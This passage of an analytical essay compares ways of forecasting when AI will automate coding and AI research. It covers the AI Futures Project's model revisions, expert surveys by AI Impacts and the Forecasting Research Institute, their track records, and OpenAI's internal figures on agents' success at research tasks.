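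The forecasters have since conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that relying on the time horizon has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. Lifland defends the newer model as better tested than the 2025 one and less likely to contain simple bugs, but he still sets his own forecast later than the model's. This adjustment is reasonable because the model's answer can shift by 21 years, but it leaves readers relying on Lifland's judgement at least as much as on the model.

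### Why the medians moved

In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the timeline in AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time it was published in April 2025, the team considered it faster than their medians, though close to the single most likely year for most of them.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
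| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | later than the scenario's 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. The forecasters' own views moved less than the models' outputs. Lifland's median shifted by about two years, even though he describes the superhuman coder as a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. After news coverage of the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to correct misunderstandings about how far their views had moved in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

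Three months after the new model came out, both medians moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. The forecasters switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons continued the fast trend since 2024. Their estimates of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

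The last change is the most subjective, and its effect was roughly six months. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by a little over six months. By comparison, if about 11 doublings are left, cutting each from 5.5 months to 4 saves over 16 months. Faster measured growth therefore probably mattered more than Kokotajlo's impression of one model. Lifland's median moved about as far, although the update mentions no change to his required horizon.

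The forecasters also gave some weight to evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Some company researchers they respect still expected automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it later. But they reasoned that if nobody at the companies thought coding automation was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

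### Using uplift and revenue instead of time horizons

In August 2026, the forecasters added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Their favourite uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus 1, the part AI contributes, and assume it grows exponentially. The date then depends on three numbers: the current uplift, the time uplift minus 1 takes to double, and the uplift at which the automated coder exists.

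Kokotajlo's estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how changing one estimate at a time affects the date, counting from mid-August 2026.

| Current uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Required uplift | Automated coder |
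|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |

The required uplift of 32 is the full model's median. Kokotajlo chose a lower number because the full model doesn't account for AI being less efficient than people at some coding tasks. Switching between the two numbers moves the date by less than four months, so the uplift method largely avoids having to decide what an automated coder requires.

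The forecast is much more sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study of developers found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Using 4 instead of 1.2 shifts the forecast by 20 months. Researchers can narrow this range by studying engineers who are already at work, but they can't observe what horizon a future automated coder will need.

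The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually strong for its release date. But the earlier figure was the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one was a geometric mean, so the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months partly out of respect for other forecasters who thought growth was slower.

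Revenue is easier to measure. Across past models, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company to have when it first builds an automated coder. The index rises by about 15 points a year, which would keep revenue growing tenfold annually, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and assume five- to sevenfold annual growth. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months.

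The obvious weakness is that a company can increase its revenue without improving its models, for example by raising its profit margins or using more of its chips to serve customers. The method also requires guessing how much money an automated coder would bring in, which seems as hard to judge as the required time horizon. All three forecasters gave uplift the most weight when combining the methods.

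Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave almost the same date, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. This seems only partly justified. The same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. They tried to choose the numbers before seeing the results, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. The methods also share assumptions about how quickly effective compute will grow. If that growth slows, all three dates will be too early.

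Kokotajlo and Lifland also still disagree despite having seen largely the same evidence. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* observed that their medians for a more advanced milestone hadn't moved closer together as the dates approached. Lifland replied that this was "somewhat concerning". The model shows which parameters account for the disagreement, but not whose values are better.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

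The forecasters also use AI 2027 as a forecasting tool. They compare its measurable predictions with what happened, estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, and stretch the remaining timeline to match. For example, if the scenario puts a milestone 18 months after its start and events move at 75% of its pace, the milestone arrives after 24 months.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, though its author considered these the easiest predictions to verify. The forecasters themselves graded 2025 lower, at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, they put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions they counted and how they combined them, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early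 2028 at 60%.

A single percentage hides large differences between the predictions. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that in the 65% grading, AI's uplift to research was 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue was 80%. The blog argued that the overall figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are poor measures of how useful AI is. A reply noted that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The forecasters explain the low uplift score by saying they now think AI was helping less at the scenario's start than they had assumed. That lower starting point makes reality look further behind, and makes a percentage of the scenario's pace hard to interpret.

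The choice of predictions also affects the grade. For the August grading, the forecasters dropped benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and computing predictions for late 2025. They kept a prediction about how much the public would care about AI, which was their biggest miss. In the comments, they considered whether they should have left it out, since public interest doesn't make AI more capable. Excluding it would have raised the measured pace and brought the forecast forward. Their argument is sound, but a decision to exclude the prediction would have been more convincing if they had made it before seeing the result.

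The less measurable parts of the scenario had mixed success. The forecasters think its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was accurate. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes chips a priority in mid-2026, but as far as they know, that hasn't happened.

Until August, the forecasters had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed they did not. All their dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so if a company pauses training and the milestone comes late, it will be difficult to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

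### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later, the forecasters made their largest revision towards earlier dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level that the AI 2027 scenario reaches five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

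They now focused on a later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. In November, all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. The update describes several ways to estimate the date.

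| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research is | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |

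For the earliest date, the forecasters used the August model and its ranges but kept only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the runs that remained.

Filtering is a standard way to update a simulation on new evidence, but it works best when the model's structure is right and only its parameter values are uncertain. Here the surviving runs came from a part of the distribution that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. They tried to find out why the model had missed the acceleration, but the results were inconclusive. If the model missed it because it represents the process wrongly, the same error affects the February date. The other methods avoid some of this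 problem, and they mostly give dates in the second half of 2027 or later.

The revision also depends heavily on a single estimate about one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal data contradict the fast forecasts, because the length of real research tasks its agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 had projected.

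Other critics accept part of the revision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The forecasters gave this step a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, while people who expect a long delay between the two usually think the obstacle is elsewhere, such as in collecting data from other fields. METR's finding is no reason for them to expect a shorter delay, even if it convinces them that AI research will be automated sooner.

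## The case for asking panels of experts

The AI Futures forecasters are a few people who build a model, choose its inputs and then correct its output. A panel draws on the judgement of dozens or thousands of people, most of whom have no model of their own to defend. The organisers can also ask people outside AI the same question and compare the answers. Panels usually give much later dates than extrapolated trends do, though they often forecast a more demanding milestone than automated AI research. The case for asking experts is that they may know about obstacles a trend line leaves out.

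### What people know that a line leaves out

Forecasting from a fitted line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it. People who do the research can name obstacles that might prevent this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Sixteen interviews touched on constraints that could slow the path to automated research or change its direction. A shortage of computing power came up in 11 of these and a shortage of data in five.

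Fifteen of the researchers also distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and they often expected deciding to be harder for AI. Two thought that generating ideas was fairly easy and that the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to identify those few, and a model tends to learn what is typical of its training data, not what is exceptional. METR's tasks come with a goal and a scoring rule, so agents' time horizons could keep growing without the agents getting better at choosing what to research. A person can add a delay to a forecast to allow for this possibility, although nobody knows how long the delay should be.

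Experts can also give reasons why a trend might speed up. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, but a month-long software project splits fairly well into parts. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour pieces of work, other agents might be able to plan a much larger project and hand out the pieces. The length of the projects AI can complete, measured by the time one person would need, could then start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

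### How organisers turn opinions into a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to everyone it could reach from six of these venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part.

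The response rate was low, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. To reduce this risk, the team paid participants and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on risk would be no more or less likely to respond. It also looked up details about people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond. Those in this group who did respond expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents, so a full response from the group would probably have made the survey's forecast earlier.

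AI Impacts asks some people how likely a milestone is to be feasible by each of three fixed years, and asks others for the year by which it has each of three fixed probabilities of being feasible. Someone in the second group might answer 2032 for 10%, 2045 for 50% and 2090 for 90%. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then combine the curves into one. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

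Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to people's answers and combining them both involve several judgement calls. Three answers don't determine the shape of a curve, especially far beyond the last year a person mentioned. The result also depends on how the forecasts are combined. If three people name 2030, 2040 and 2140 as their 50% dates, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2070.

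The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which replaces one-off surveys with monthly questions to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry over three years. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. AI experts know more about AI, but people who expect AI to matter are also more likely to become AI experts. Superforecasters have a record of predicting other things well, so a large gap between their answers and those of the AI experts is a reason to look at the arguments behind both.

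A panel's median forecast can hide both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts. A good deal of doubt about the dates would therefore have remained even if all the experts had agreed on their central estimates.

### Two questions, half a century apart

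AI Impacts asks some people when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

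| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for that round, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

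The gap is hard to justify logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent has to be inconsistent, but the group's answers can't both be good forecasts. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large and think differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of nurses and judges, while "task" makes them think of things they have already seen a computer do.

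Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction. The review treats full automation as requiring businesses to use the machines. That would make a later date sensible, but AI Impacts' definition only requires that the machines could be built. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way. The review also found that changing how a question is framed, without changing the definition, can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

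Since AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, changes between surveys are easier to interpret than any single date. In 2016, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, 45 years away. By December 2024, it was 18 years away. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before and after the boom that followed ChatGPT. All three revisions made the date earlier. People who weigh evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so the pattern hints that researchers have updated too slowly. Three revisions are too few to establish this, especially since one accounts for most of the change.

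The 2042 date was also old by the time AI Impacts published it in September 2026, because the respondents had answered before reasoning models and coding agents came into wide use. They probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws respondents from. Both problems probably make the date too late as a summary of what researchers thought in autumn 2026.

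Both milestones are much more demanding than automating AI research, because they cover every task or every occupation. A forecaster who uses 2042 as the date for automated AI research is therefore unintentionally forecasting something much harder. AI Impacts does ask when machines could take over the occupation of "AI researcher". In 2023, people skipped that question more often than any other, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

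### The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), sets a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

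The panellists first estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated when. The median expert chose 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster chose 2047.

News reports can easily omit the condition, which changes the forecast. If the chance of AGI this century is 80% and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. By 2065 it is 60%, so an unconditional forecast would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of answers to separate questions, and possibly no panellist gave both.

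A much looser definition produces very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it hadn't been trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years away at most, compared with 24 years for the institute's experts. The poll was small and online, so part of the gap may come from who answered. But a researcher can consistently believe that AGI exists today under the looser definition and that no system will meet the institute's definition before 2050.

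The researchers in the Cybernews poll also disagreed about *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that helps build a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% said it already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. Whether it existed in October 2026 should be partly a factual question about AI laboratories, so the disagreement suggests that many of the researchers understood the term differently, or that few people outside the companies knew what was happening inside them.

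Even a well-run survey of experts can include a question that readers misunderstand. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the closest match to what had happened. The median answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability. The blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two are different. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 25% while giving rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

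### If AI can do the research, will progress speed up?

The panel's dates for AGI provide little information about AI research in particular. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about it directly in the pilot study mentioned at the start, which METR describes in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). The AI forecasting specialists gave a sharp acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Only eight specialists and ten superforecasters took part.

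The organisers measured progress in effective compute. If a new model uses twice as much computing as an old one and its methods halve the computing needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Both groups forecast whether effective compute would grow, over a two-year period before 2029, at three times its average pace from 2018 to 2024. They thought the supply of physical computing was unlikely to accelerate that much, but saw more room for a sudden gain in the techniques companies apply after a model's initial training.

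The participants then answered again under various assumptions. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the specialists' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would settle most of the disagreement. This is useful to benchmark designers, because few participants changed their forecasts when they assumed success on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench. Many already expected AI to pass that level by 2027.

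The specialists' tiny change is odd, though. Learning that AI can do month-long research should leave a forecaster's probability of acceleration unchanged only if the forecaster was already almost sure AI would be able to do it, or thought this ability had little to do with acceleration. A group's median doesn't have to follow this rule exactly, and with eight people it is the average of the middle two answers, so one specialist with a different view could have moved it noticeably. Only five of the eight had a relevant degree or research experience in machine learning, and METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general.

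The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Specialists generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent this. So the two groups could agree about automated AI research and still give very different dates for broad changes in society.

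### Forecasters who have seen the chart

Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that forecast dates have moved earlier across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also point to Metaculus, a website where members of the public post and revise forecasts. Its forecasts for when AI would pass various thresholds of general ability went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even for questions that include tests of robotics. They consider this agreement a stronger signal because the methods are independent, although they warn that all of them have serious limitations.

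The methods are less independent than this suggests. In four of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers used growing task length as a key measure of progress towards automated research, and several participants cited METR by name. One researcher at a leading AI company said of METR's trend, "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar", and estimated that perhaps five more doublings would bring a 40-hour horizon. If a panel includes this researcher, its median partly reflects METR's trend, and a forecaster who averages the two counts the same data twice.

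METR published its chart in March 2025, after the first three AI Impacts surveys and the one in December 2024, so the chart can't explain why the researchers surveyed moved their dates from 2061 to 2042. They were reacting to some of the same models but judged them in their own way. Their surveys are therefore more useful as a separate check than newer ones, despite their age.

Experts also influence one another. Field and colleagues found that participants tended to think like the people they worked with. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said their work inside the companies had let them see sceptical predictions fail. The academics had been through decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that people who raise the idea of explosive growth risk being "derided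 for being a bit of a crackpot".

Company researchers have better information because they see unreleased models and know which tasks their colleagues no longer do by hand. But people who believe in rapid AI progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. The interviews can't show which effect is larger. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part, ten of them through recommendations or existing contacts, so the split between companies and universities is more informative than the exact proportions. Because the two groups disagree, a panel's forecast date depends partly on how many people its organisers recruit from each.

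### How good have the forecasts been?

The usual test of probability forecasts is *calibration*. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many different events a 10% chance each, about one in ten will happen. Checking calibration requires many questions whose answers are now known. Nobody knows yet when AGI will arrive, so organisers have to test their panels on nearer-term questions and hope that the results carry over.

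The longest record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the short-term questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Those questions covered AI and other risks, such as climate change and pandemics.

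Both groups underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). That miss alone could be bad luck, but bad luck is a less likely explanation when the benchmark forecasts missed in the same direction.

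The newer panel made a similar mistake. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

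The panel's five-year forecast came true within weeks, so it was probably too pessimistic, but the test had only 15 problems, too few to measure by how much. The 14% forecast amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems in total, two fewer than GPT-5.2. If the 15 problems are a random sample of what such a test might contain, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%.

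The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. In spring 2026, the best measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly all the progress the panel expected over more than eight months had happened within three weeks. METR then stopped actively updating that series, so the forecast may look accurate at the end of the year only because nobody measured later models in the same way.

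The experts' longer forecast is stranger, because it implies that progress will slow sharply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 takes 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. But the experts gave AI only a 50% chance of succeeding, by 2030, at 80% of software tasks that take people eight hours or more. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, so if they meant the middle of 2030, they expected each doubling to take almost three years. Extending METR's trend from Mythos Preview, with its 131-day doubling time, gives an 8-hour horizon in October 2026.

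The experts may have had good reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown. Some might have read "eight hours or more" as including projects that take weeks, which would be a much harder test than an 8-hour horizon. But the simplest explanation is that they answered the two questions separately and didn't notice what the answers implied together. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was more consistent with the trend. In late 2025, though, when the two groups disagreed, the experts had usually predicted faster progress.

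Individual forecasters have also had to revise quickly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra raised her forecast to over 100 hours.

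Her January forecast combined trend and judgement, and the judgement moved it in the right direction but not far enough. She had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all the work of AI research by the end of 2026, with people supplying neither ideas nor labour. Some other forecasters had told her this was too high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. She still saw research judgement and creativity as AI's weaknesses, and considered full automation much more likely over the next three to five years than in 2026. A fourfold change in the time horizon she expected therefore had little effect on her forecast for full automation.

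### Does a missed benchmark make the dates wrong?

The main defence of the panels, which Cotra's two forecasts illustrate, is that someone can be badly wrong about a coding score and still be right about when AI will match professionals in every office job, because that date depends on much more than coding. The errors in forecasting benchmarks would discredit a date of 2050 only if the panellists had based it mainly on benchmarks.

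Forecasters' results for 2025 lend this some support. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's events about equally well, though those who expected it later did very slightly better. The difference is too small to be evidence for either early or late dates.

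The defence is weaker if the panel missed because it misjudged the pace of progress. If the panel is five years behind on everything, AGI arrives in 2045 instead of 2050, and its forecast was reasonable. But if it thinks AI progresses at half its real speed, the 24 years of progress it expects will take 12, and AGI arrives in 2038. Either error could explain the missed benchmark forecasts. The panel has started to correct itself. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, it raised its expectations of how much AI will matter by 2040, though only by 0.2 points among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters on a ten-point scale.

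The defence is also stronger for some milestones than for others. Coding and mathematics are a small part of professional work across the whole economy, so underestimating AI's ability at them needn't ruin a forecast that covers every occupation. But they are a much larger part of AI research, so a panel that keeps underestimating AI at programming is more likely to predict too late a date for automated AI research than for AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it.

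## The case for judging by research work inside laboratories

AI companies can measure how well agents do research more directly, by counting how much of the work their own researchers give agents every day gets finished. OpenAI and Google released such counts in the autumn of 2026, and some critics of the benchmark forecasts think forecast dates should be based on these figures instead. At OpenAI, the success rate on several-hour tasks at least doubled between March and October. But agents reliably complete only tasks that would take a person a few minutes, far less than METR's trend would suggest.

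### What benchmarks leave out

Most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, as Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Workplace tasks often depend on one another and involve dealing with colleagues or the outside world. The goal may be unclear or change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Witkin bases his case against METR's chart partly on METR's own list of such differences.

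In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calls this a selection bias. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so their tests leave out messier work.

Companies train their models on the same kind of task that benchmarks use. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and dependable signal of success, which coding and mathematics provide. As Newsroom America explains, it is harder to apply to something like choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Agents may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that benchmarks can include. If so, the gap between benchmarks and research grows with each new model, and a forecaster can't correct for it by dividing every horizon by the same number.

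### How OpenAI counts a success

In September 2026, OpenAI published coding agents' success rates for January to July, and it published a longer series in November. The tasks are requests that people in OpenAI's research organisation made to the agents during their normal work, rather than tasks written as a test. The company calls everyone in that organisation a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

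Real requests have no answer key, so for the September figures OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the records. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and calculated a success rate for each group. The rates cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and the charts leave out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and times them, but OpenAI estimates how long its tasks take people. If the tasks take people twice as long as OpenAI thinks, the agents' horizons are also twice as long. Leaving out unclear outcomes also reintroduces some of the bias that Naam finds in benchmarks. It is usually clear whether a bug fix works, but it may take months to learn whether an analysis was sound, so research with the least clear outcomes is probably under-represented here too.

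The September rates also included tasks on which people had helped. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. The November rates are for work that agents did on their own. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method between the two posts, so it would be a mistake to treat the difference between a September figure and a November one as progress.

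### What the agents could and couldn't do

OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed rose from 13% to 35%, with no apparent slowdown in either group.

The averages cover very different kinds of work. Three of the rates in the table come from OpenAI's introduction to its November report, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

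| Kind of work | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Success rates vary by a similar amount across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

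A training experiment can need several of these. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to build an environment, launch a run in it and monitor the run. If the three steps succeeded independently at the rates in the table, all three would succeed about 8% of the time. Failures aren't actually independent, and a researcher can repair one bad step and carry on. But an agent that is good at monitoring training runs is still far from able to do the whole experiment alone.

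These figures barely cover choosing what to work on, because researchers seldom delegate it. In its September post, OpenAI divided research into six phases, from deciding what to do to communicating results, and found that high-level planning still made up a very small share of what agents wrote. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra mostly credited people with the key ideas. But some who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas jointly with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought they were still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

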